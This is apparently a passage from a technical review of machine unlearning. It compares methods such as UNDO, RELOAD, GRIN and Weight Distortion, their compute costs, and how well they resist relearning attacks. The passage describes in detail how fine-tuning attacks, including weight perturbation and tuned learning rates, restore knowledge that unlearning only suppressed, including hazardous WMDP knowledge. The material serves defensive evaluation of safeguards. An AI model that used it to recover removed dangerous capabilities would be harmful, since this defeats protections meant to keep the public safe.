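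Resetting the last layers makes some sense in image networks, because the early layers mostly detect colours and simple shapes that every class needs, but it seems to remove too little. Zuo, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Machine Unlearning Through Fine-Grained Model Parameters Perturbation* that EU-k and CF-k with k at 5 or 10 left accuracy on the forget set significantly higher than other methods did. That alone doesn't prove the methods failed, because a classifier that never saw those images might still recognise most of them.

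Comparing with a retrained model is more informative. In *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) made classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, unlearn a random tenth of their training images. After CF-k, accuracy on the forgotten images differed by 18 percentage points from that of a model retrained without them. Newatia and colleagues note that in a related test CF-k and EU-k kept high accuracy on the retain set because they barely changed the weights.

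### What the competition entries damaged

The leading entries in the 2023 NeurIPS competition mostly damaged weights throughout the network. The organisers had trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, to sort photographs of faces into ten age groups, and it reached 96.4% accuracy on new photographs. The forget set contained the images of people asking for deletion, about 2% of the training images, and none of those people appeared in the retain set.

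Participants submitted code without seeing the data or the models. The code had to run unlearning on 512 copies of the model within eight hours, or less than a minute per copy. The organisers intended this limit to be roughly 20% of the time needed to retrain.

The final score was a forgetting score multiplied by two ratios, which compared the unlearned model's accuracy with a retrained model's on retained images and on new images. For the forgetting score, the organisers showed each forgotten image to 512 unlearned and 512 retrained models. They looked for the rule that best separated the two groups by their confidence in the correct answer, and used that rule's error rates to estimate ε, the privacy measure defined earlier. Each increase of 0.5 in ε halved the image's points.

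Triantafillou and colleagues later analysed seven of the eight best entries, and six of them damaged weights:

| Entry | Damage | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Sebastian | Resets 99% of the weights, sparing the largest | Retain set, with a penalty for differing from the original model's level of certainty |
| Kookmin | Resets the 30% of convolutional weights with the smallest gradients | Retain set, with the other convolutional weights learning at a tenth of the speed |
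| Seif | Adds noise to the convolutional weights, then a much smaller dose before the last pass | Retain set |
| Sun | Resets the final layer, then adds noise to random layers before each of several passes | Retain set |
| Amnesiacs | Resets the first and final layers | Original model's predictions on held-out images, then the retain set |
| Forget | Resets random layers, in several cycles | Original model's predictions on retained images |

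Convolutional weights, which belong to the layers that scan an image for patterns, make up most of a ResNet. The seventh entry, Fanchuan, left the weights undamaged. It first pushed the model's predictions on forgotten images towards uniform guesses, then alternated between separating those predictions from the ones on retained images and repairing the model.

When Triantafillou and colleagues rescored the entries with more models, several beat five published methods, both on forgetting alone and on the final score. The Sebastian entry forgot best but had its score cut the most for reduced accuracy, which isn't surprising, since it resets 99% of the weights. It was also by far the best entry on a dataset of handwritten characters, with its settings unchanged. Fine-tuning only on the retain set did badly, because the model still identified the age group of 93.6% of the forgotten faces, against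 85.6% for retrained models.

Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024) found a different ranking in a larger comparison, *Deep Unlearn*. They tested 18 methods, including seven competition entries, on five datasets and two network designs, and searched 300 settings to tune them. The competition's best method was less reliable on other datasets and designs. Masked Small Gradients, which appears to be the Kookmin entry under another name, was consistently among the best. Well-tuned fine-tuning on the retain set was also a reliable baseline, although it did poorly in the competition. How heavily a model's weights need to be reset or noised therefore seems to depend partly on how well the developer tunes the retraining.

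Both studies evaluated models by their answers and by how well an attacker could tell whether a record had been in the training data. They did not measure how quickly the models relearn the removed knowledge, so a model could score well by suppressing that knowledge without erasing it.

### When the repair brings the forgotten data back

Repairing a model on retained data is the same operation as a relearning attack by someone who has only retained data. Siddiqui et al. show that this attack can undo unlearning almost completely in image classifiers.

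Siddiqui et al. trained ResNet-18 on the 50,000 training photographs of the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset and chose 500 of them to forget. In one setup these were a tenth of the airplane images, and in another they came from all classes. They picked unusual images because a classifier that has never seen a typical airplane photograph will still label it correctly, so relearning a typical image doesn't show whether the model had forgotten it. A model retrained without the unusual airplanes labels slightly under half of them correctly.

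The team applied a range of unlearning methods for 100 epochs (full passes through the data), then fine-tuned each model for ten more on the retain set, with 0, 10 or 100 of the forgotten images added. It measured accuracy on forgotten images held out from the fine-tuning. Among the methods tested, SCRUB pushes the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original ones, Circuit Breakers does the same to its internal representations, and Random Relabeling trains it on random labels. All three brought accuracy on the forgotten airplanes down to around 50%, near the retrained model's level. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone then raised their accuracy to nearly 100%, but barely changed the retrained model's.

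The retrained model, which served as the control, did not improve, so ordinary airplane photographs alone do not contain enough information to classify the unusual ones. That information must have survived in the unlearned models' weights. When the team replaced the retain set with photographs the model had never trained on, recovery was somewhat weaker. Training on examples a model has already seen seems to help it partly recover others it learned alongside them.

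TAR, a method developed to make language models resist this sort of tampering, gave no extra protection here. The same pattern appeared with a larger network, with CIFAR-100 and with higher-resolution images.

A developer who damages a model too lightly may therefore undo the forgetting during the repair. Imperfect filtering makes this worse, because a lightly damaged model that trains on a forbidden document the filter missed may only need to reconnect weights that are still there, whereas an oracle would have to learn the skill from scratch.

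### Pushing the weights further away

The methods that recovered most easily had barely moved the weights, so Siddiqui et al. tried to increase the distance from the original model. They proposed three methods, all of which keep training on the retain set:

- *Weight Distortion* adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then fine-tunes the model.
- *Weight Dist Reg* adds a term to the loss that rewards distance from the original weights.
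- *Connectivity-Based Fine-Tuning* raises the loss at the midpoint between the original weights and the current ones, which puts a barrier between the two models.

Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg resisted relearning much better than existing methods, and they also moved the weights furthest. Connectivity-Based Fine-Tuning was less effective. It created the highest barrier but left the model fairly close to its starting weights. The team concluded that distance predicts resistance better than barrier height does. In language models, distance is a much weaker predictor, as described earlier.

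Weight Distortion adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, about the spread that a common initialization gives the widest layers of a ResNet-18 (√(2/4,608) ≈ 0.021). In UNDO's terms, this adds roughly a full set of fresh random weights to those layers without shrinking the old ones. That fits the UNDO sweeps, in which noise mattered mainly when most of the old weights remained.

The most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new photographs. Weight Dist Reg and Connectivity-Based Fine-Tuning can also be applied after another method, and both made most of the models treated this way much harder to restore.

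### Mixing in fresh weights at every step

Weight Distortion and UNDO damage the weights once. Influence Eliminating Unlearning, which Tran and Woo published in April 2026, damages them slightly at every training step:

new weight = α × old weight + (1 − α) × N − η × g_retain + c × η × g_forget

Here N is a fresh random draw, η is the learning rate, and g_retain and g_forget are the gradients of the loss on the retain and forget sets. The constant c, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly training raises the loss on the forget set. In this formula α is the share of the weight that the step keeps, whereas in UNDO it is the share replaced. A setting of 0.999 therefore changes the weight only slightly here but would replace almost all of it in UNDO.

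If each step keeps 0.999 of the old weight, then 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37 of it remains after 1,000 steps, ignoring gradient updates, and less than 1% after 5,000. Meanwhile, g_retain keeps rebuilding what the network needs for the retained data, so the network never has to recover from one large change.

The random part adds up much more slowly, because independent draws largely cancel. Without the gradients, its standard deviation levels off at √((1 − α)/(1 + α)) times that of one draw, or about 0.022 times for α = 0.999. Tran and Woo write that after enough steps the weights can count as freshly initialized, but by this calculation their standard deviation would be about 45 times smaller than that of fresh weights. Most of the effect must therefore come from shrinking the old weights.

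Tran and Woo move the weights towards random values because training gets easier as it proceeds. The condition number, the ratio between the steepest and shallowest curvature of the loss, tends to fall during training, and a high value slows learning. If the update raises the condition number for the forget set, relearning that set should take longer. Their proofs assume a convex loss, one with a single valley, which neural networks don't have, so the argument motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it works.

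In image classifiers, the method mostly worked as intended. One test removed a random 30% of the training images from a ResNet trained on TinyImageNet, another collection of small photographs:

| Model | Accuracy on retained images | Accuracy on forgotten images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without them | 93.0% | 47.0% | 54.6% |
| Fine-tuned on the retain set | 88.8% | 60.9% | 56.2% |
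| Fresh weights mixed in (c = 0) | 88.1% | 50.8% | 54.0% |

Adding the g_forget term did not improve on fresh weights alone. When the model had to forget 30% of the data, and that data was whole classes rather than random images, plain fine-tuning came about as close to the retrained model as the new method did.

To measure relearning, Tran and Woo fine-tuned each unlearned model on the forget set and added up how far its loss was above that of a fully trained model at each step. A higher total means slower relearning. On the classifiers, their models scored high and stayed close to retrained models in accuracy.

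The result was different for Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, where the aim was to stop it from producing nudity. The noised models looked safer but relearned slightly faster. Mixing in fresh weights on top of ESD, an existing unlearning method, cut the nudity score from 0.413 to 0.224, but the relearning total also fell from 538 to 524, and to 517 with the g_forget term added. With SalUn, another existing method, the total fell from 530 to 525 and then to 507.

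Tran and Woo suspect that the optimizer is the cause, since they relearned with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, while their theory covers plain gradient descent. Another possibility is that the noised models were better overall. Their images of unrelated subjects were more realistic, and a better model may learn anything faster, including what it was supposed to forget. In either case, a developer can't assume that a recipe that slows relearning in a classifier will also slow it in a generative model.

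### Choosing which weights to reset

Damaging fewer weights shortens the repair, provided the developer finds the right ones. RELOAD, the method proposed by Newatia and colleagues, also lets an organisation delete the forget set before unlearning starts. The loss on the whole training set is the sum of the losses on the forget set and the retain set, and gradients add up in the same way. If the organisation stores the total gradient g_all at the end of training, it can later compute the forget set's gradient without the forget set, as g_all − g_retain. The method then has four steps:

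1. Move every weight once in the direction of g_all − g_retain, which raises the loss on the forget set.
2. Give each weight a "knowledge value", KV = (|g_all − g_retain| + ε) / (|g_all| + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.
3. Reset the chosen share of weights with the lowest values.
4. Fine-tune the model on the retain set until it stops improving.

A low value means the forget set's gradient is small compared with the total. Newatia and colleagues interpret this as a sign that training has already fitted the weight closely to the forget set.

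A weight with g_all = 0.50 and g_retain = 0.49 has a knowledge value of 0.01/0.50 = 0.02, ignoring ε. A second weight, with g_all = 0.10 and g_retain = −0.30, has a value of 0.40/0.10 = 4. RELOAD resets the first weight and keeps the second. One weakness of the rule is that a weight with no influence on the forget set also has a forget gradient near zero, so the score can't be used to tell it apart from a weight that fits the forget set well.

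A test on photographs of house numbers suggests that the reset causes most of the forgetting. The task was to forget the digit 8. After the first step, the network still rated 8 the most likely answer for a picture of an 8. After the reset, it answered 2 and could no longer tell any digits apart. Fine-tuning restored its ability to recognise the other digits, and it no longer labelled any image as an 8.

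RELOAD came within 0.3 points of the retrained model on the CIFAR-100 test in which CF-k was 18 points away. When the task was to forget 100 images from a single class, RELOAD was 3.4 points away and CF-k was 21.8 points away.

*LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection* (Anjarlekar and Pombra, 2026) introduces GRIN (Gradient Ratio-based Influence with Noise), a method for language models that uses almost the opposite rule to RELOAD. GRIN scores each weight as |g_forget| / (|g_retain| + ε) and selects the weights with the highest scores, because changing them should hurt performance on the forget set a lot and on the retain set only a little. The two weights above would score 0.01/0.49 ≈ 0.02 and 0.40/0.30 ≈ 1.3, so GRIN would select the second, which RELOAD keeps.

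The Kookmin entry reset weights with small gradients, while Zuo and colleagues found that noise on the most sensitive weights gave the deepest forgetting by their own measure. These opposite rules can't both be the right way to locate knowledge. Both produce good scores, though, which suggests that how much the weights are damaged and how well retraining repairs them matter at least as much as how they are ranked.

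GRIN also uses noise differently, more to improve fine-tuning than to destroy what the weights hold. A trained model's gradients are small, so Anjarlekar and Pombra add a little Gaussian noise to the selected weights to give later updates larger gradients. They then fine-tune only those weights with an ordinary unlearning loss, which uses both the forget set and the retain set.

### Tests on language models

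RELOAD and GRIN are the two methods here with results on language models, and neither set of main results includes a relearning attack.

Newatia and colleagues tested RELOAD on TOFU, a benchmark of fictitious authors, with Llama-2-7B-Chat and a smaller model. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, a statistical test found no detectable difference between the unlearned model's answers and those of a model retrained without them (p = 0.40, where a value below 0.05 would count as a difference). General usefulness rose slightly. Unlearning on Llama took eight minutes on one GPU, changed less than 7% of the weights and used less than 0.025% of the retain set.

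When RELOAD had to forget 5% or 10% of the authors, it still removed the facts, but the repair failed and the model's general abilities stayed damaged. Newatia and colleagues attribute this to limited computing, which restricted them to at most 195 repair examples. This is plausible, but they didn't test a larger repair set, so the method has worked on language models only for a very short list of facts.

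Anjarlekar and Pombra ran GRIN on a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model that had to forget 10% of the TOFU authors. They fine-tuned it to decline questions about those authors, then checked whether its answers contained the key facts:

| Method | Key facts in answers about forgotten authors | Key facts in answers about other authors | Probability of the key facts for forgotten authors |
|---|---|---|---|
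| Before unlearning | 94.8% | 95.6% | 0.971 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 2.7% | 87.0% | 0.921 |
| Fine-tuning all weights, with noise | 1.7% | 88.5% | 0.900 |
| Fine-tuning selected weights | 1.6% | 93.3% | 0.956 |
| GRIN (selected weights, with noise) | 1.5% | 93.3% | 0.948 |

Selecting which weights to fine-tune helped the model retain what it was meant to know. Adding noise cut the share of key facts the model retained about forgotten authors from 2.7% to 1.7% when the team fine-tuned every weight, and from 3.6% to 1.6% when the team chose weights with WAGLE, an earlier selection rule. With GRIN's selection rule, noise made almost no difference.

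The last column measures the probability the model gives the correct key facts when a tester supplies the correct answer and scores it. After GRIN, the model almost never stated the facts in its own answers, yet it still gave them a probability of about 0.95, hardly lower than before. It had learned to decline the questions while keeping the facts, which is suppression. Some of that probability may come from the surrounding words of the answer, but a model that never saw these invented authors should give their details a much lower probability.

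GRIN did better on dangerous knowledge, where the fine-tuning method was NPO, which directly lowers the probability of unwanted answers. Accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions fell from 45% to 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model's score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.7%. But fine-tuning all the weights without noise lowered WMDP accuracy to 28.2%, so noise and selection together lowered it by about two more points. Earlier results on RMU show that a low score on these questions can rise again after modest fine-tuning.

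For lasting removal from language models, the evidence for distillation is stronger than the evidence for repair without a teacher model, although the distillation evidence comes mostly from small models. Image classifiers may also be a poor guide to how heavily a language model's weights must be damaged for unlearning to last. Siddiqui et al. tested whether models could recover 500 particular photographs, while a skill like Korean draws on a large part of the training data and overlaps with the model's other abilities.

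The developer could use the Korean and arithmetic setups to test whether the unlearned teacher adds robustness or only saves the work of filtering. They would noise one copy of the reference model and repair it on filtered text, and noise a copy of the unlearned teacher by the same amount and repair it by distillation. Once both models perform equally well on the retain set, the developer would run a relearning attack on each. Leaving a small share of Korean documents in the filtered text would show how quickly a damaged model relearns Korean when the filter misses some documents.

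## What it costs in compute and retained ability

Rebuilding a model takes computing time, and the rebuilt model may never regain some of its old abilities. A developer can save some computing time with a shorter repair, but that leaves more damage behind. Lee and colleagues measured UNDO's computing time and the resulting loss of ability in the Korean and arithmetic tests. They then tried the method on a much larger open model, with a far shorter repair than the small tests suggest it needed.

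### Measuring the price

The robustness score defined earlier measures what the developer gets for the compute spent. It can be calculated from losses as well as accuracies. Suppose that after a relearning attack, a model that was only unlearned has a Korean loss of 4.0, the oracle has 6.0 and an UNDO student has 5.2. The student's score is (5.2 − 4.0) / (6.0 − 4.0) = 0.6.

The *compute ratio* measures what the developer spends:

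compute ratio = S_UNDO / S_oracle

S is the number of training steps. The arithmetic oracle trained for 1,000 steps, so a student that needs 200 steps of distillation to reach 95% of its teacher's retain performance has a compute ratio of 200 / 1,000 = 0.2.

These percentages are relative to the cost of training an oracle from scratch on perfectly filtered data, not the cost of the original training run. The two costs are the same in the arithmetic test, because the oracle and the reference model both trained for 1,000 steps. In the Korean test, the oracle saw only half as many tokens as the reference model, so each percentage would be half as large if measured against the original run. For a commercial model, the dangerous text might be a tiny fraction of the data, so the two costs would be nearly equal.

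The ratio leaves out the teacher's brief unlearning (10 steps for arithmetic and 100 for Korean with MaxEnt) and the work of sorting a whole corpus to train the oracle. It also treats all steps as equal, although a distillation step takes more computation. Ordinary training needs a forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, and a backward pass, which works out the weight changes and takes roughly twice as much computation. Distillation adds a forward pass through the teacher, so a step takes about four units of computation instead of three. A distillation run with 60% of the oracle's steps would then use about 80% of the oracle's computation, and one with 80% of the steps would use about 107%.

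That correction applies directly to the arithmetic test, where the batches were the same size. In the Korean test, each distillation step covered 240 documents and each pretraining step covered 400, so the smaller distillation batches more than offset the teacher's share of the compute.

### The trade-off curve

UNDO matched the oracle's robustness with 60 to 80% of the oracle's training steps at the highest values of α, the mixing coefficient that sets how much of each weight the developer replaces. For Korean, robustness rose roughly linearly with compute, and each additional tenth of the compute for a full retraining added between 12 and 17 points. For arithmetic, early compute added more robustness than later compute.

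How robustness rises with compute matters to a developer with a fixed compute budget. If it rises steeply and then flattens, a partial run makes more sense, whereas if it rises in a straight line, each extra unit of compute adds the same robustness, and the right amount depends only on how much the developer values robustness. Two small tests can't show which pattern a real dangerous skill would follow.

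Stopping distillation before the student fully matches the teacher also saves compute. When Lee and colleagues compared UNDO with other methods at α = 0.6, they let students stop 5% to 33% short of the teacher's retain performance, to compare models with similar abilities. Two of the competing methods aim at robustness without rebuilding the model. SAM (sharpness-aware minimization) looks for weights where small changes barely affect the loss, and RepNoise scrambles the model's internal representations of forget text. UNDO combined retained ability with lasting forgetting better than either, after both 40-step and 500-step attacks.

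Searching for a good α can take more compute than the final run. Trying eight values with five random seeds each takes 40 runs. If the average run used a quarter of the compute of a retraining, the search would use as much as ten retrainings. At commercial scale, a developer would have to search on small models, even though the Korean and arithmetic tests needed quite different values of α.

### Is a third of a retraining too much?

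Fabien Roger found the UNDO results underwhelming. He had hoped for near-perfect robustness at about 1% of pretraining compute, but reaching even 50% robustness took around 30% of the compute needed to train from scratch, which he called "brutally expensive". If a pretraining run cost $200 million, reaching 50% robustness would cost about $60 million.

One member of Lee's team replied that the score understates how well the method works because the simulated attacker was so strong, with many learning rates to choose from and millions of tokens of forget data. This is a weak defence because the oracle and the plainly unlearned model face the same attacker, so a harsh attack doesn't by itself lower the score. The team member also pointed out that developers previously had no option between shallow unlearning and full retraining. Roger agreed but doubted that many would want the middle option.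 He argued that a run using half the compute of retraining doesn't save much compared with a full distillation, adds risk to an expensive operation and gives less protection.

Another reply was that the percentages are better for comparing noise levels than for predicting how much compute a company would need. Full distillation in these tests took about as much compute as retraining, which surprised people on both sides of the discussion. One participant had expected it to take closer to 10% of pretraining compute. If that were achievable and the whole curve shrank in proportion, half the robustness would take about 3% of the compute needed for retraining, and Roger's objection would be much weaker.

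The team had two guesses about why distillation was so slow. They used a distillation temperature of 1, and a different setting might speed up learning. The reference models may also have been undertrained, which would make the retraining baseline too short and distillation look slow by comparison.

The undertraining guess fits the evidence poorly. The experiments in *DETER* follow a common rule of about 20 training tokens per weight. The Korean reference model had 20, while the arithmetic model had only a third of a token. If undertraining had inflated the ratio, the arithmetic student should have needed a larger share of its pretraining corpus than the Korean one. But at α = 0.6, it needed only about 20%, against about 35% for Korean. The two skills differ in other ways, so this doesn't rule the guess out. The effect of temperature would be easy to test by repeating one run at a few settings.

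The team's best reply is that, for companies that already distil their large models into smaller ones, Unlearn-and-Distill could require little extra compute beyond the unlearning step. This requires the student to start from random weights, or at least from weights that never had the skill. Starting from an existing small model trained on the same web text would put the skill back before distillation begins. The team acknowledged that the extra compute also depends on choices such as whether a company distils before or after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

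### A trial on hazardous knowledge

Lee and colleagues' more realistic trial used Gemma-2-2B, which Google trained on 2 trillion tokens. They aimed to remove the knowledge behind the biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, while keeping the general knowledge that MMLU measures.

The team trained teachers with MaxEnt and RMU for 90 steps each. It swept the settings, kept three candidates per method and subject, and chose the one with the best retained ability as the teacher. To make the student, it set α = 0.25 and β = 0, which multiplies every weight by 0.75 and adds no noise.

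To repair the student, the team trained it on 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the number Google had used. Each run took about seven hours on one H200, a high-end Nvidia graphics processor. The team didn't have Google's training corpus, so it mixed its own from educational web pages (35%), Wikipedia (35%), conversations written by other language models (29%) and a few questions and answers about Wikipedia articles.

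UNDO slowed relearning for both kinds of teacher and both subjects, under a range of fine-tuning attacks. The students' MMLU scores were 4.88% lower on average. SAM and RepNoise reached a similar balance between lasting forgetting and general ability, so UNDO no longer had the clear lead it had in the small tests.

The team also tried stronger damage with the same short repair:

| α | MMLU accuracy after repair | Share of the original model's lead over guessing |
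|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 0.55 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.49 | 80% |
| 0.35 | 0.37 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0% |

MMLU questions have four options, so a model that guesses scores about 0.25. The last column shows how much of the original model's advantage over guessing remained. Even the mildest setting removed a fifth of that advantage. At α = 0.6, which Lee and colleagues used in the small tests, the model did no better than guessing.

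Distillation on 300 million tokens came nowhere near reversing the damage, even though the damage was pure shrinking, which loses no information. That supports the team's explanation that the repair was far too short. The repair text may also have covered too little of what MMLU tests, since a student can only learn what a teacher knows about history or law from text about those subjects. The team expects developers with the original corpus and more compute to avoid both problems. This is reasonable, but nobody has tested it with a longer repair.

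### Scaling the estimate to a full repair

The amount of text needed to fully repair Gemma-2-2B at α = 0.6 depends on whether it scales with the pretraining corpus or with the number of weights. If repair takes a fixed share of the corpus, the 35% from the Korean test becomes 700 billion tokens, and the 20% from arithmetic becomes 400 billion. If it takes a fixed number of tokens per weight, the total is at most 14 billion tokens for Gemma's two billion weights, because the Korean student used at most 700 million tokens for 100 million weights, or seven per weight.

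The table extrapolates the time from the seven-hour trial. None of the figures below its first row comes from an actual run.

| Assumption | Tokens | Time on one H200 |
|---|---|---|
| The trial itself (α = 0.25) | 300 million | 7 hours |
| Same tokens per weight as Korean (α = 0.6) | up to 14 billion | up to 2 weeks |
| Same share of corpus as arithmetic (α = 0.6) | 400 billion | 13 months |
| Same share of corpus as Korean (α = 0.6) | 700 billion | 22 months |

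The table omits the arithmetic test's tokens-per-weight rate because the Gemma trial contradicts it. At that rate, a full repair would take about 130 million tokens, but the Gemma student at α = 0.6 was still performing at chance after 300 million.

At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, the largest estimate comes to about $49,000, a small expense for a company that trains models. But the cost grows with the size of both the model and the corpus. A model with a hundred times as many weights would cost about $4.9 million for the same number of tokens, and leading models also train on more text. The estimates for Gemma differ by a factor of 50, and a single run at 14 billion tokens would narrow that range considerably. If the student recovered most of its MMLU score in that run, the fixed-share estimate would be far too high.

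How much robustness a developer would get for the money is just as uncertain. The score sets plain unlearning at zero, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that unlearning with RMU did worse relative to filtering as models grew. A score of 0.5 may therefore represent a different level of robustness for a large model than for a small one.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a larger run of UNDO or Unlearn-and-Distill, or independently replicated either. Later research on lasting removal has mostly used other methods, such as suppression during pretraining in *DETER*.

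### What the same money could buy

A developer with the compute for 60 to 80% of a retraining should also consider a full retraining with better defences. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtering the pretraining data made models more than ten times as resistant to tampering as the best safeguards added after training. Suppression during pretraining adds little compute. The main recipe in *DETER* uses one suppression step for every 50 ordinary ones, or about 2% more steps. With a billion weights, the suppressed model had to train on 2.09 million tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model's loss on such text, about 20 times as many as a model with filtering alone needed. Its loss on general text rose by only 0.01.

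These methods have to be in place before training starts, so UNDO makes more sense for a model that already exists, particularly when the developer discovers the unwanted skill late.

Retraining on filtered data also reduces ability somewhat, mostly in neighbouring subjects. In the same billion-weight comparison, filtering out medicine barely changed the loss on general questions (+0.03) but raised the loss on biology questions by 0.44. Suppression raised the biology loss by 0.59, and RMU raised it by 1.13. An average over MMLU can hide this damage, so a developer should plan separate tests of the subjects closest to the forgotten one.

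Pruning takes much less compute than any of these, since it needs only a few passes over sample text to decide which weights to remove, but it reduces the model's general ability. *Distance Is Not Enough* pruned a Llama model with three billion weights to make it forget invented facts, then measured how much of the forgotten text could be extracted after an attack. On average, the extraction score rose by 0.05 for the pruned model, by 0.28 for one unlearned with RMU and by 0.02 for one retrained without the facts. But the pruned model scored 0.50 on general usefulness, against about 0.66 for the other two. A gentler pruning setting raised the usefulness score to 0.56 but made the forgetting slightly less robust.

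### Spending in stages

No one can yet predict how much compute UNDO would need on a large model, so a developer should commit compute in stages, starting by training a small oracle and attacking it. The oracle's resistance is roughly the most that UNDO can achieve. In *DETER*, the billion-weight model trained with document filtering needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical text to match the unfiltered one. That filter was imperfect, so a true oracle might take longer to relearn the skill. But if even a clean oracle relearns it that quickly, a robustness score of 1 means very little protection, and the developer should look for other safeguards.

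The next step is a partial UNDO run on the real model, using about 10% of retraining compute. Roger first dismissed partial UNDO but later decided it could serve as a rehearsal for a full distillation. If the lightly damaged student resists relearning better than its teacher and recovers its general ability as quickly as expected, the full run is more likely to work. A disappointing result is harder to interpret, because the student keeps much of the teacher's weights and may fail for a reason that wouldn't affect a student with random ones. The small-model rehearsal described earlier would help show whether the failure came from those retained weights or from leaks in the teacher's outputs.

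The developer should also plot retain performance against tokens during the rehearsal, not just record a final score. If performance is still climbing when the run ends, as it may have been in the Gemma trial, more compute should help. If it has levelled off well below the teacher's, the repair text probably lacks something the original corpus had, and the developer should fix the data before running more steps.

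## Testing whether the forgetting lasts

The last step is to attack the repaired student. An attack can fail for reasons unrelated to forgetting, such as a poorly chosen learning rate, so the developer also has to check the attack.

### Four models under the same attack

In the 500-step relearning attack described earlier, Lee and colleagues measured each model every five steps and kept the best result for the attacker among the ten learning rates at each point. The resulting curve combines different runs, so it represents an attacker who picks the best learning rate for the number of steps available, which is a suitably pessimistic assumption.

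Averaging over attacks can hide one that succeeds. Suppose 27 of 28 attacks leave a model guessing at 25% accuracy and the last restores it to 70%. The average is 26.6%, which looks like nearly complete protection, but an attacker needs only one attack to work. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tested their method, TAR, against up to 28 attacks and reported its average protection. According to Lee and colleagues, a few of those attacks recovered the knowledge completely. The range of attacks is still worth copying. Tamirisa and colleagues varied the optimizer, batch size and learning rate, ran attacks of up to 5,000 steps, and kept adding attacks that had broken earlier versions of their method. They excluded attackers who could use a significant fraction of the pretraining compute, since those attackers could train their own model.

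The score after an attack should also be compared with controls. Lee and colleagues' arithmetic oracle reached about 50% under this attack, so a student that reaches 55% may have kept very little of the skill.

The plainly unlearned teacher is the opposite control. If it doesn't recover the skill either, the attack is too weak to distinguish suppression from removal. The reference model shows the original skill level. The robustness score uses only the teacher and the oracle, so the tester should also report the other two models' results and each model's retain performance.

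A developer who can't afford to train an oracle can partly replace it with a test on held-out forget data. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* uses such a test, called Retraining on T. The tester splits the forget set into T (80%) and V (20%) so that facts in one reveal as little as possible about facts in the other. The developer unlearns both parts, the attacker trains only on T, and the tester measures recovery on V. If the model starts answering questions about V again, most of that knowledge must have survived in its weights. Siddiqui et al. used the same reasoning when they tested image classifiers on forgotten photographs held out of the attack.

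This design works well for a list of separate facts but poorly for a skill like Korean, because any Korean text teaches a model something about other Korean text. For such a skill, an oracle is the only clean comparison.

### Attacks that fail for the wrong reason

*Distance Is Not Enough* shows how much the details of an attack matter. The target was a one-billion-weight Llama model that had been trained with RMU to unlearn a tenth of the fictitious authors in TOFU. The attacker made one pass through the forget and retain data. The extraction score measures how much of a forgotten answer the model can complete when given its opening words.

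| Attack learning rate | Extraction score, retrained model | Extraction score, RMU model | General usefulness, RMU model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.581 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.062 | 0.047 | 0.584 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.587 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.103 | 0.611 | 0.592 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.135 | 0.358 | 0.550 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.109 | 0.134 | 0.445 |

A tester who tried only the lowest or the highest rate would have concluded that RMU had removed the facts. The lowest rate barely changes the model, and the highest damages it so much that it can't recite anything well.

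The choice of attack data can mislead in the same way. The RMU model's extraction score was 0.039 after an attack with retain data alone, 0.038 with forget data alone, and 0.461 with both together. Part of the difference may come from the length of the attack, since one pass through the combined data takes many more steps than one pass through the forget data. The optimizer mattered too. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, plain gradient descent recovered nothing from any model, and the Adafactor optimizer ruined them all.

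*Distance Is Not Enough* keeps a setting only if at least one unlearned model's extraction score rises by 0.10 or more, because otherwise the attack can't show which model is more robust. The rule is sensible, but it requires including at least one model that the tester expects to fail.

Very long attacks are uninformative because they teach the facts even to a model that never had them. After ten passes, the RMU model's extraction score reached 0.999, but the retrained model's score also rose from 0.060 to 0.365. A tester should report scores throughout the attack, because a wide early gap between a student and an oracle can shrink later.

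### Attacking a model with hazardous knowledge

For the trial on Gemma-2-2B, Lee and colleagues used more varied attacks. They varied the form of the attack text (passages, or questions and answers), its mixture with unrelated material, and its length. In some attacks they also damaged the weights slightly before fine-tuning, using the same shrink-and-perturb formula as UNDO. They report seven configurations in the main text and six in one place, but their table lists eight.

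They ran every attack configuration against UNDO, their own method, but only the most promising ones against all copies of the other methods. This guards against choosing attacks that happen to work badly on UNDO. For each method, they reported the attack that worked best against it.

Choosing the attack separately for each method mattered for RepNoise, which resisted the other attacks fairly well but was much more vulnerable when the attacker perturbed the weights first. One possible reason is that its protection depends on a precise arrangement of weights, which a small perturbation disrupts while leaving the knowledge usable. Perturbing the weights takes almost no compute, so every test suite should include it. But it may favour UNDO, whose students have already undergone a much larger perturbation of the same kind.

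The Gemma trial has no oracle, because training one would have meant repeating Google's training run on filtered data. So the team could show that UNDO slowed relearning compared with plain unlearning, but not how close it came to real forgetting.

### UNDO against SAM, RepNoise and UNDIAL

Lee and colleagues compared the methods in the Korean and arithmetic setups before any attack, after 40 steps of relearning, and after 500 steps. For Korean, 40 steps is about 650,000 tokens. They plotted each model's retain performance against its forget performance so that a method could not look better by damaging the model more.

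Before the attack, GradDiff and MaxEnt offered good trade-offs between forgetting and retained ability, so testing only at that stage would have given little reason to spend compute on distillation. Both methods deteriorated quickly under attack. SAM and RepNoise also lost much of their forgetting as the attack grew stronger, leaving UNDO ahead of all the other methods.

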